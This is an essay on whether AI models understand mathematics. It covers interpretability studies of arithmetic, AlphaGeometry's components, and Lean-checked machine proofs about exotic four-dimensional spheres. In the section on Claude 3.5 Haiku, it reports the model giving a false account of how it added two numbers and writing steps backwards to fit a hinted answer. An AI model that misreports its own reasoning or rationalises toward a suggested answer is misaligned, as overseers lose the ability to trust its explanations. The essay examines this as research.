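To check that the models use the helix, they gave the model GPT-J a sum, changed the first number, and then replaced the activations for the changed number with those the helix predicted for the original. This was about 86% as effective at restoring the original answer as copying in the real activations. They also traced where the model builds a helix for the total and where it reads off the answer, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They suspect that this step uses the trigonometric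 identities for adding angles. Later researchers have disputed the same step in the smaller network.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it also represents the 12 months as a circle and could have found the answer by going halfway round. The same 28 neurons do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

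Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activations from one question to another. When they copied the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the state for "six months after August" into a plain sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The second answer is especially revealing because 14 and 114 have the same position on all the circles the model uses for addition. The circle of months is easy to find in the model but doesn't seem to take part in the calculation.

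Researchers still disagree about the overall method language models use to do arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and says that nobody has yet established a unified account. The digit and circle accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a circle with 10 positions gives the units digit.

### A false report of a correct sum

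Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, then asked the model how it had done it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two main paths that run at the same time. One estimates that the total is near 92, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. But the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as children learn to do at school.

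According to Anthropic, the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, so its explanations aren't based on the method it uses. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations written by people who carried the 1. It had to learn to add without such guidance, because people's writing doesn't show what happens inside a network.

The tracing technique captures only part of the model's computation, and Anthropic warns that some of what it shows may come from the technique itself. So tracing can't completely rule out that the model also does something like carrying. But the two paths it found are enough to produce the answer, and neither appears in the model's report.

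Someone who believed a false report like this would expect the model to be as reliable with ten digits as with two, because carrying works the same way for numbers of any length. But combining an estimate with a last digit works only if the estimate is within 5 of the true total, which is much harder to achieve with long numbers.

### Whether a model must be able to explain what it understands

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026), the philosophers who credited the modular adding network with "principled understanding", discuss the common view that if you can't explain something, you don't really understand it. They think the view works well enough for people, because the abilities to explain, predict and correct mistakes usually occur together in people. For example, a teacher who finds that a student can't explain long division has good reason to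 expect other problems with it.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models are different because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output, some reinforcing one another and others competing. A model may therefore be good at a task but bad at explaining how it does it, or the reverse. It may not even have a single method to report. They cite research on GPT-2, an early language model, in which repeated searches for the part responsible for a task found several parts with little overlap, each able to do the task alone.

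They propose looking for "sound circuitry". Roughly, a model's internal states must correspond to the things that matter in the subject and affect one another in ways that match how those things are related. The model must also use this circuitry in the right cases, and the circuitry must determine the output. The experiments on months show why the last condition is needed. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but for 63% of the wrong answers that Feucht and colleagues tested, copying the internal state into a plain sum produced the correct total, such as 30. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month, such as June for 30.

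These conditions are a sensible guide to when we should trust a model, which is Queloz and Beckmann's main concern. It is less clear that they capture understanding, because the wheel with 113 notches seems to meet them too. If the student understands more than the wheel, that is surely partly because she can give reasons.

### Reasons for an answer and reports of a process

Claude's account of its addition was false as a description of how it reached 95, but it was still a good reason for thinking that the answer is 95, because adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens proves that 36 + 59 is 95. Plato's condition for knowledge requires a reason of this kind. The count of triangles explains why the square on the diagonal has twice the area, without describing what went on in the boy's mind. Suppose he had picked the diagonal because it looked about the right length, and then worked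 through the triangles by himself. He would know the answer as well as Socrates did, even if he later misremembered how he had first thought of it.

People know a lot of arithmetic without being able to report accurately how they do it. Someone who sees at once that 6 + 9 is 15 may have no idea whether she remembered it or took 1 away from 16. She might say she added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 when she had really rounded 59 up to 60. Anthropic remarks that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. We should expect this ignorance if people's knowledge of the method is tacit.

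Being able to state a good reason isn't enough, however. A pupil could memorize the proof about the triangles and recite it without following it. If someone pointed out a mistake in the proof, she would still believe the conclusion, because she believes it only on her teacher's word. For the proof to give her knowledge, her belief has to depend on it. The belief may have come from somewhere else, so long as she would reconsider it if the proof failed. The boy showed this kind of dependence when he gave up the 3-foot side because its square had an area of 9.

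Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations of its own method are only sometimes accurate. When Anthropic's researchers gave it a problem that involved the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote down matched the steps they found inside it, including finding the square root of 64. When they gave it a harder problem with a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote down steps that would lead to the hint. A person who chose reasons to fit a suggested answer in this way would not gain knowledge from the argument, even if the answer happened to be right.

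The sum of 36 and 59 could belong with either case. The model gave the right answer and then a valid argument for it, so we can't tell whether the argument could have changed the answer. A more informative test would be to alter the path that works out the last digit, so that the model answered 98, and then ask it to explain. If it added the units, carried the 1, arrived at 95 and corrected itself, its belief about the sum would depend on reasons in the way Plato's condition requires, even though it misreports how it adds. If it wrote a fluent argument for 98 instead, the explanation would be just another output, with no bearing on what it believed.

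## AlphaGeometry and the division of credit inside one system

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in plane geometry, has one part that suggests ideas and another that constructs the argument, whereas a language model that adds two numbers and then justifies its answer uses one network for both. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. It solved 25, nearly as many as an average gold medallist. Researchers can run its parts separately or replace them to study how much of the geometry each supplies.

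### How a proof gets an extra point

AlphaGeometry's deductions come from a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules to statements in a restricted notation. Each rule derives a new fact from facts that already hold, and the engine keeps applying the rules until they produce nothing new. It uses algebra to handle long chains of angles, ratios and lengths. It treats an angle as the difference between the directions of two lines, so an equality of angles becomes an equation such as a − b = c − d. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d it derives b = d, because a + c equals 2b by the first equation and 2d by the second.

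Many proofs need a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that purely symbolic deduction can't introduce one. When the engine gets stuck, a small language model reads the problem and writes a construction, such as a fourth point that completes a parallelogram. The engine then starts again with the new point. The two alternate for up to 16 rounds, and the system explores up to 512 alternative sequences of constructions at once.

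Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. In their example, the engine fails, and the model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. This creates two smaller triangles, ABD and ACD. AB = AC is given, BD = DC because D is the midpoint, and the triangles share the side AD. Triangles with three matching sides have matching angles, so angle ABD equals angle ACD. Since D is on BC, these are the angles at B and C.

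The proof depends on D, but the model's output, "Let D be the midpoint of BC," is a construction rather than a claim about the triangle, so it can be useless but not false.

The model learned to make such proposals from proofs produced with the same engine it works with, without seeing any human proofs. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and had the engine deduce what it could from them. Another routine traced each conclusion back to the facts and points its proof required. If the proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, as with D, the routine moved that point from the statement into the proof as an example of a useful construction. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used such a point. None of the 30 test problems was among them.

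### Scores with parts removed or replaced

The engine solved 7 of the 30 problems with its geometric rules alone, and 14 when algebra was added. With hand-written heuristics for choosing extra points, it solved 18, and with the trained language model it solved 25. With suggestions from GPT-4, a general language model of the time, it solved only 15. GPT-4 solved none when it wrote whole proofs by itself.

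Trinh and colleagues also tested a model trained only on proofs with extra points. With it, the system solved 21 problems instead of 25. So training on ordinary deductions, which contain no constructions, made the model better at suggesting constructions, probably because the model has to learn what this particular engine can do with a new point. A different engine might not need a new point. The ancient mathematician Pappus proved the isosceles theorem without D, by comparing triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB.

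In 1978, the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published a method that avoids extra points in a different way. It turns a theorem into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates and checks whether the equations for the premises imply the equation for the conclusion. For the isosceles triangle, we can place B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (u, v). Then AB² is u² + v² and AC² is (c − u)² + v², so AB = AC means that c(c − 2u) = 0. B and C are different points, so c isn't 0 and u must be c/2. The tangents of the base angles, v/u and v/(c − u), are then both 2v/c, so the angles are equal. No step uses the midpoint of BC, although u = c/2 puts A directly above it.

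Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used it to solve 15, even though their software could express only 26 of the 30. It solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds on a laptop, and AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 without a language model. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27, more than the human gold medallists' average of 25.9.

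Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) used no neural network in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their engine solved 15 problems alone and 25 when extra points were chosen at random. Their program HAGeo, which prefers points that lie on several lines or circles at once, solved 28. For example, it might measure the diagram, find that the midpoint of a segment falls on an existing circle, and try that midpoint. Their engine is about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and can also recognise when two differently named points coincide, so some of the improvement may come from the engine rather than the choice of points.

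By then, Google DeepMind had a stronger system of its own. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 problems, and 42 of a larger set of 50 covering every olympiad geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. Its engine alone solved 15 of the 30 and 16 of the 50. The new system has larger language models, a much faster engine, and parallel searches with a shared pool of proven facts.

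### Olympiad geometry in 2026

Language models now solve olympiad geometry along with the rest of the contest. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote got all 42 marks in July 2026, a year after models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI got 35. According to the Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026), Huawei also announced a perfect score, and only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one.

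Computers can now also check more of the proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 for the olympiad's geometry problem because its general prover, AlphaProof, worked in the proof-checking language Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that Lean's library lacked concepts such as incircles, so many geometry problems were impractical even to state. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has since presented Lean-checked proofs for 44 olympiad geometry problems, including one from 2026. Its system combines a geometric plan with algebra of the kind Wu used.

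Stating the problem correctly is still difficult. "D lies on BC" can mean that D is anywhere on the line through B and C, or only between them, and Lean will accept either version. The MechGeo system translated 43 older olympiad problems into Lean, then disproved 14 of its own translations by constructing counterexamples. Human experts worked out the intended meaning of those 14 problems and corrected the statements, which the system then proved.

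### Whether the engine or the model knows geometry

AlphaGeometry's engine has a good claim to the kind of reasons Plato required, because it can trace each conclusion back to the premises it depends on. In one case, the trace showed that a proof didn't need the premise that a certain point was a midpoint, so the proof established a more general theorem than the one the researchers had entered. The engine supplied the list of premises, but the people who read it recognized that the theorem was more general.

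The engine can also make errors that the system doesn't catch. Duan and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2020 problem treats two angles as equal, which follows only if three particular points lie on one line, and the proof never establishes that they do. They therefore count AlphaGeometry's score as 24. They suspect a programming mistake. Ryle thought that a skilled person notices and corrects lapses, and by that standard the engine is more like his well-regulated clock than a skilled person.

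The model contributes something closer to know-how than to knowledge of facts. In a 2024 problem about the midpoints and incentre of a triangle, AlphaGeometry 2 added a single point that made a right angle with two of the corners. The engine could then find the similar triangles it needed, and the proof received full marks. Chervonyi and colleagues say their geometry experts see "superhuman creativity" in many such solutions. But the model doesn't have to know why a point will help, because the engine finds that out by trying it.

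### The Chinese Room and the answer that the whole system knows

Perhaps neither part knows geometry but the two together do. We can test this answer with Searle's Chinese Room. Suppose a woman who has never studied geometry receives problems in AlphaGeometry's notation. She applies the engine's rules by hand and, whenever she gets stuck, works through the language model's multiplications. She would eventually write out a correct proof without knowing that "coll a b c" means that points a, b and c lie on a line. According to the systems reply, her ignorance doesn't matter because the system as a whole understands.

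Searle answered in 1980 that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in her head. The whole system would then be inside her, and she still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. His answer is less decisive than it looks, because she might prove the isosceles theorem in symbols but be unable to say whether a roof with two equal rafters has the same slope on both sides. That suggests two unconnected sets of abilities in one head, so her failure to understand needn't limit what the memorised system understands. Searle thought this reply simply assumed that the system could understand, and he was partly right. It removes one reason for denying that the system understands but gives no reason to believe that it does.

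One reason would be that the whole can do something its parts can't. AlphaGeometry proves theorems that its engine can't prove alone. But the combination of AlphaGeometry and Wu's method also proves more theorems than either does alone, and it is only two programs running side by side until one finishes. If two students work in separate rooms and hand in whichever answer comes first, they may get a better mark than either would alone, but this doesn't create a third student who knows more than they do. AlphaGeometry is more of a unit than that combination because its engine works on the points its model proposes. In AlphaGeometry 2, the model also receives the facts the engine has already deduced.

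The Chinese Room is also a weaker objection for geometry than for conversation. A conversation in Chinese may be about things the room has no contact with, such as food. But a theorem about midpoints is true of pairs of numbers, and AlphaGeometry has a diagram in the form of such pairs. Its engine uses them to check, for example, that three points aren't on one line. Searle could reply that the coordinates are just more symbols, but a mathematician has no physical contact with points either, because points have no size.

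### When a tool is part of the knower

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a way to decide what belongs to a knower in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in his notebook, much as other people recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks, because he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts it without checking. They also suggested that he must once have consciously accepted the information.

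AlphaGeometry's engine meets the first three of these conditions for the system it is part of. It runs in every round, and the system accepts its deductions automatically, including the mistaken one from 2020. By contrast, the separate program that found the hole in Freeborn's torus ran only after training, and the network never used its result.

But Otto already wants to see an exhibition and has beliefs about where to go, so the notebook extends a mind that exists without it. If neither the engine nor the language model is a knower to begin with, connecting them doesn't create a case like Otto's. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have objected even to the original example, arguing that a close connection with a tool doesn't make the tool part of a person's thinking.

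A mathematician who uses AlphaGeometry is more like Otto. If she consulted it as routinely as he consults his notebook, and trusted it as readily, Clark and Chalmers would have some reason to count its theorems among her beliefs. Duan and colleagues instead had an olympiad gold medallist check their program's proofs, as we would check another person's work. If the mathematician trusted the program more, it would be more like a part of her mind, but she would be less likely to find a mistake such as the one in the 2020 proof.

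### What the makers supplied

People put a lot of geometry into AlphaGeometry before it solved anything. Its geometric rules came from earlier work by Shang-Ching Chou and colleagues. Trinh and colleagues added the algebra and translated the olympiad problems into the system's notation. Even the random training problems depended on human concepts, because the permitted constructions included some like the centre of gravity of a triangle. Trinh and colleagues say this is why random sampling rediscovered some well-known theorems.

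The makers of a system need not know the proofs it finds. One problem proposed for the 2009 olympiad asks for a proof that a triangle is equilateral if three points constructed inside it form an equilateral triangle. As far as Chervonyi and colleagues knew, every existing solution relied on calculation or on a proof by contradiction using inequalities. AlphaGeometry 2 can't use those methods, so its makers expected it to fail. It added 13 points and found a proof that used only angles and ratios. The makers deserve credit for building a system that could find the proof, but they learned the proof from its output.

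### What removing a part can show

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems, but only 16 without its language models. When Chervonyi and colleagues had the models write whole proofs without the engine, the models didn't complete any, though most of the steps were correct. So the system loses 26 solutions without the models and all 42 without the engine. These losses add up to 68, more than the 42 problems it solved, because the 26 that needed both parts are counted twice.

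The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory, divides such a total by averaging what each part adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The engine adds 16 problems if it comes first and 42 if it comes second, so its share is 29. The models add 0 or 26, so their share is 13. This is a reasonable way to split a prize, but it doesn't measure knowledge. A calculator can't add without its battery, but that doesn't mean the battery knows arithmetic. The calculation also treats the two parts as independent, although the models learned from proofs generated by an engine.

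Replacing a part can be more informative than removing it. AlphaGeometry's language model added 11 problems to its engine's score, but random points added 10 to the score of Duan and colleagues' faster engine, so the language model's gain alone is not clear evidence of insight. A problem may also have several useful constructions. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a language model that often proposes different points from AlphaGeometry's for the same theorem, and sometimes fewer.

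How a system chooses its points matters more on harder problems. Duan and colleagues collected 409 problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7. Of the 71 rated from 4 to 5, choosing points at random solved 18 and HAGeo solved 36, with the same engine and the same number of attempts. This is good evidence that HAGeo's rule, which people wrote, picks out useful points. AlphaGeometry solved 13 of the 71, but with a slower engine and a much smaller search than in its original test.

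Limiting the number of guesses is another way to test how much a model knows about which point to add. Chervonyi and colleagues did this with 26 olympiad problems that require extra points. Their models solved 2 when they could give only their single most likely answer. With 32 varied answers per problem they solved 9, but the engine still had to check which answers worked.

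## Machine proofs about four-dimensional spheres and the mathematicians' understanding

People can read AlphaGeometry's olympiad proofs from beginning to end, and contest judges have marked some of them. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI released six papers, about 465 pages long in total, in which an internal AI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, established the main result, so mathematicians could rely on it when they had barely begun to read the argument. Nobody outside the company could yet explain the theorem, and it isn't obvious who, if anyone, knew it.

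### What an exotic sphere is

The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, because two numbers, such as latitude and longitude, give a position on it. It consists of the points in ordinary space for which x² + y² + z² = 1. The standard four-dimensional sphere, which nobody can picture, consists of the points in five-dimensional space for which v² + w² + x² + y² + z² = 1. Four numbers are enough to give a position within any small patch of it.

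Two spaces are topologically the same if we can match their points one to one in a way that is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly the same if some matching is also smooth in both directions, meaning we can differentiate it as often as we like. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of matching with the function y = x³. This function matches the real numbers one to one with themselves, and its inverse, the cube root, is continuous but not smooth at 0. The cube root of 0.001 is 0.1, which is 100 times as large, and the cube root of 0.000001 is 0.01, which is 10,000 times as large. This ratio grows without limit near 0, so the slope there is infinite.

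This doesn't make the number line exotic, because the matching y = x passes both tests. An exotic four-dimensional sphere is topologically the same as the standard one, but no matching between them is smooth in both directions. To prove that a space is exotic, we have to rule out infinitely many matchings at once. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two spaces that are smoothly the same. The invariant has to depend on smoothness, so the Euler characteristic, which revealed the hole in Freeborn's torus, can't distinguish an exotic sphere from the standard one. It is 2 for every space that is topologically a four-dimensional sphere.

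The original Poincaré conjecture is about three-dimensional spheres, and Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) notes that Stephen Smale settled the topological question for five or more dimensions in 1961, and Michael Freedman settled it for four in 1982. Mathematicians had known since 1956 that exotic seven-dimensional spheres exist, but nobody had found one in four dimensions or proved that there were none.

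### Two routes to the result

One of the two routes in the papers uses Khovanov homology, which assigns an algebraic object to any set of closed loops, knotted or not. Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had extended it to four-dimensional spaces by defining "lasagna modules". Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that a lasagna filling is a surface inside the space with some small balls removed. The surface meets the edge of each ball in a set of loops, and each ball has a label taken from the homology of those loops. Mathematicians form the module by treating certain fillings as equivalent and allowing fillings to be added together.

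In the standard sphere, every filling is equivalent to a multiple of the empty one. The model built surfaces out of pairs of parallel tori facing opposite ways and proved that, in its new spaces, these surfaces are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The new spaces therefore can't be smoothly the same as the standard sphere. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (Yang, 2026) describes a further result that is easier to grasp: one of the new spheres with a ball removed won't fit smoothly inside the standard sphere. Removing a ball from the standard sphere leaves another ball, which does fit, so this result alone would show that the new sphere is exotic.

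The other route counts solutions of the nonabelian monopole equations, which mathematicians borrowed from physics. The Lean proof uses such a count to show that one space is exotic. One example is enough to disprove the conjecture, which was about all four-dimensional spheres. The papers also construct infinitely many different exotic spheres, but the Lean theorem doesn't cover this.

### What Lean checks and what it can't check

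A Lean proof starts with a formal statement, and each step after that must follow by fixed rules. A small core program checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. GeekRadar cites a public report that Lean accepted the proof of the exotic sphere, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms and contains no "admitted" steps, which an author marks as true without proving them.

As with the mistranslated olympiad problems, Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. For example, its main mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0, so Lean will accept a proof that 1/(1/x) = x for every real number, including 0. Someone who didn't know this convention would misunderstand the theorem. Similarly, if the formal definition of a topological sphere had accidentally included a four-dimensional doughnut, the conjecture would have been easy to disprove and the proof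 would have been useless.

The mathematician Najib Idrissi writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that somebody still has to check that the formal statement expresses the mathematics being claimed. Go Check Yourself began its audit of the exotic sphere by checking whether the Lean statement matched the standard conjecture without hidden assumptions. Comparing the two takes far less work than reading 465 pages, but only someone who knows what the conjecture means can do it. So the Lean proof greatly reduces, but does not eliminate, the geometry people need to know to rely on the result.

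### Knowing a theorem without following its proof

Philosophers have discussed this situation since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. If some maps needed a fifth colour, at least one of them would have the fewest countries. Appel and Haken showed that such a smallest exception must contain at least one of nearly 1,500 patterns of countries. They used the computer to show that a map containing any of these patterns could not be a smallest exception, because a four-colouring of some smaller map would lead to a four-colouring of the whole, so no exception exists. The computer's part took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could check it all by hand.

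In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this proof changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. They had expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through every step. He thought they believed the part no one had surveyed because they had evidence that computers work properly, much as physicists trust an instrument. He imagined Martian mathematicians who come to trust a brilliant colleague, Simon, when he says he has checked something too long for them to follow. Soon their proofs include steps justified only by "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" has the same form, except that we have good reasons for trusting the computer.

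OpenAI's model resembles Simon more closely than Appel and Haken's program does, because Appel and Haken wrote their program and knew why its method worked. The model also has a record we can examine. In October, OpenAI released the model's solutions to 372 open problems, and 42% of the solutions came with complete Lean proofs (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Within four days, three proofs had to be withdrawn and 14 others needed repairs, together nearly 5% of the total. Some of those 17 proofs may still have had true conclusions, but someone who had only the model's word couldn't have told which.

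In 1998, the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that knowledge from a computer proof can be a priori, meaning that its justification doesn't rest on sense experience. He held that we are entitled to accept an intelligible statement from a rational source unless we have reason to doubt it, without first collecting evidence that the source is reliable. On his view, we use our eyes to read the statement, but seeing it isn't part of what justifies our belief. He extended this to computers, whose workings depend on the reasoning of the people who made them. Someone who learned the four-colour theorem from the program that proved it could therefore know it a priori.

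In 2024, Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey accepted Burge's conclusion about Appel and Haken, because the program automated reasoning that people already used. They denied that the conclusion applies directly to neural networks, whose workings are opaque. But they argued that connecting a network to a proof checker that automates the way people check proofs can give us a priori knowledge, even if the network remains opaque and the proof is too long to survey.

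This fits the exotic sphere well. Once Lean has accepted a proof of a correctly stated theorem, it doesn't matter how the proof arose, even if someone typed it by accident. Readers can rely on the result without deciding whether the model understands anything. Tymoczko would still say that their knowledge is partly empirical, because the check ran on a physical machine that could have malfunctioned. But this dispute is about what kind of knowledge they have, and none of these philosophers thinks that people have to follow every step of a proof to know the theorem.

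### Who knows that the conjecture is false

The readers who rely on the check have the best claim to this knowledge. They believe something true on good grounds, even if most of them depend on someone else's report that Lean accepted the proof. Morrison knows a great deal about lasagna modules, but wrote the day after the release that there was no Lean proof of that route yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", adding that this was how mathematics worked in late 2026. The remark was partly a joke, but it shows that having expertise can be very different from having grounds for belief, since the proof that best supported the result didn't use Morrison's own invention.

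Lean itself has almost no claim to knowledge. It would check a proof about 1/0 and a proof about exotic spheres in the same way, and it does nothing with either theorem afterwards. Like Ryle's clock, it meets a standard that people set. It is an excellent source of knowledge for people, but a thermometer can be one too without knowing anything.

The model has a stronger claim to knowledge because it produced an argument as well as an answer. Plato required a belief to depend on the reasons for it. In August, OpenAI reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model had also turned each of its arguments for ten earlier results into a Lean proof. This required making every step explicit, and Lean would have rejected any step that didn't follow. A system that gives up a step when the reason for it fails is doing part of what Plato asked for. But a program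 could revise its steps until Lean accepted them without having any belief about spheres. If knowledge requires belief, we would need to check whether the model keeps using the result, for example by rejecting a later argument that assumes the conjecture is true.

Perhaps OpenAI knows the theorem as a company. People say that a company knows about a fault in its product, usually because the responsible employees know about it and the company can act on the information. In that sense OpenAI knows that exotic spheres exist. But its employees can learn this from the Lean check just as outsiders can, and owning the model doesn't help them understand the proof any better.

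The remaining possibility, that nobody knows the theorem until someone has followed the argument, is too strict as a claim about propositional knowledge. It would mean that most people don't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and that mathematicians don't know many of the results they cite. It is much more plausible as a claim about understanding, because someone who has only seen the Lean report can't say why the new spheres are exotic or use the idea elsewhere.

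### Understanding as the product of mathematics

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, argued in 1994 that mathematicians mainly produce "human understanding" rather than theorems (quoted in Collas 2026). He thought the four-colour theorem was controversial mainly because people wanted to understand why it was true, not because they doubted that it was.

Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of strong results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than other mathematicians could understand them. His papers were written for specialists and assumed a lot of background. Other mathematicians soon began to leave the subject, and some advised students not to enter it because Thurston was solving its remaining problems. He concluded that he had supplied answers when people wanted to learn ways of thinking. In his later work he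 spent much more time explaining the ideas, and many others built on it.

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists made a similar argument about AI. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but calls problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they usually needed new ideas, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists fear that a mass of finished solutions will stop mathematicians from passing on ideas in this way. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Terence Tao, one of the 25, thinks solving problems at large scale is leaving entire fields much less fertile, as Thurston's theorems did on a smaller scale.

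This is a good argument about what mathematicians should value, but it doesn't show that a model can't understand a proof. The medallists would have the same complaint if a model understood the exotic spheres perfectly and nobody else did, or if a human genius published 465 pages and refused to answer questions.

Silvia De Toffoli and Duede focus on the proof itself, which they argue mathematicians must be able to share and understand. The Lean proof is easy to share, because anyone with a computer can download it and check it. The model's search for the proof has not been shared as fully. For the October results, Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs.

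Some of the October papers also seem to have failed the second requirement. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, about a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". If a proof must be intelligible, a correct Lean file that nobody can understand is only a certificate that a theorem is true. That is a reasonable way to use the word "proof", but we can still know from the certificate that the theorem is true.

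### Human proofs that few people have read

Human proofs can be hard to understand too. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on thousands of pages by about 100 mathematicians. The project's leaders announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part was missing until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in more than 1,000 pages. Until then, many mathematicians who relied on the classification had a true belief supported by an incomplete proof. Readers of the exotic-sphere theorem are in a better position than those mathematicians, because Lean doesn't accept a proof with a missing part.

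Freedman's 1982 theorem is even closer to the case, because it shows that spaces like the new ones are topologically spheres. Few topologists ever mastered all of his difficult proof, so in 2021 a group of mathematicians published a book of about 500 pages to make it accessible. Nobody suggests that the theorem was unknown before the book, but the topologists who wrote it thought that something important could be lost if the people who understood the proof retired without passing it on.

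Mathematicians are sometimes unsure of their own proofs. Peter Scholze, another of the 25 medallists, asked in 2020 for help checking one of his theorems in Lean because he worried that he or others might have missed a mistake. A team confirmed the hardest part within about six months. Scholze said the work also helped him see what made his argument succeed, which he hadn't understood when he wrote it. A person can therefore find a correct proof without fully understanding why it works, and formal checking can lead to understanding as well as certainty.

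These cases count against any rule that credits a human author with full understanding and a machine with none. The one remaining difference is that mathematicians could ask Freedman or Scholze questions. The author of an obscure proof can usually say which idea came first, what else they tried, and what would happen if an assumption changed.

### Whether the model can explain its proof

A model can answer questions too, so mathematicians might get the missing understanding by asking it. A valid explanation of why the new spheres are exotic would help a topologist even if the model had reached the result in another way, just as carrying the 1 is a valid way to explain 36 + 59 even if the model added the numbers differently.

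Idrissi's experience suggests that such explanations are often poor. He uses several models in his research and finds that they can write paragraphs that seem reasonable one at a time while "the text as a whole goes nowhere". They explain elementary details at length and mention the main point only in passing. He also hasn't seen much evidence that they can build a theory or decide which results should organise a paper. He was describing models available to him by early October, and OpenAI's internal model may write better explanations. Poor exposition also doesn't prove a lack of understanding, since many good mathematicians write badly.

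Some mathematicians' reactions support the case for crediting the model with more than calculation. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a space with a more flexible object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

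Using an idea in a new case is part of what we mean by understanding it. Sauer also remarks that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply repeatedly, so he can't easily dismiss the model's success as mere reuse. Beckmann and Queloz credit even the small adding network with a kind of understanding, so they would presumably say that a system that can use an idea in a new case has some grasp of how the facts are connected. Their later requirement of sound circuitry is harder to apply, because it concerns what happens inside the model, and Sauer could judge only the papers.

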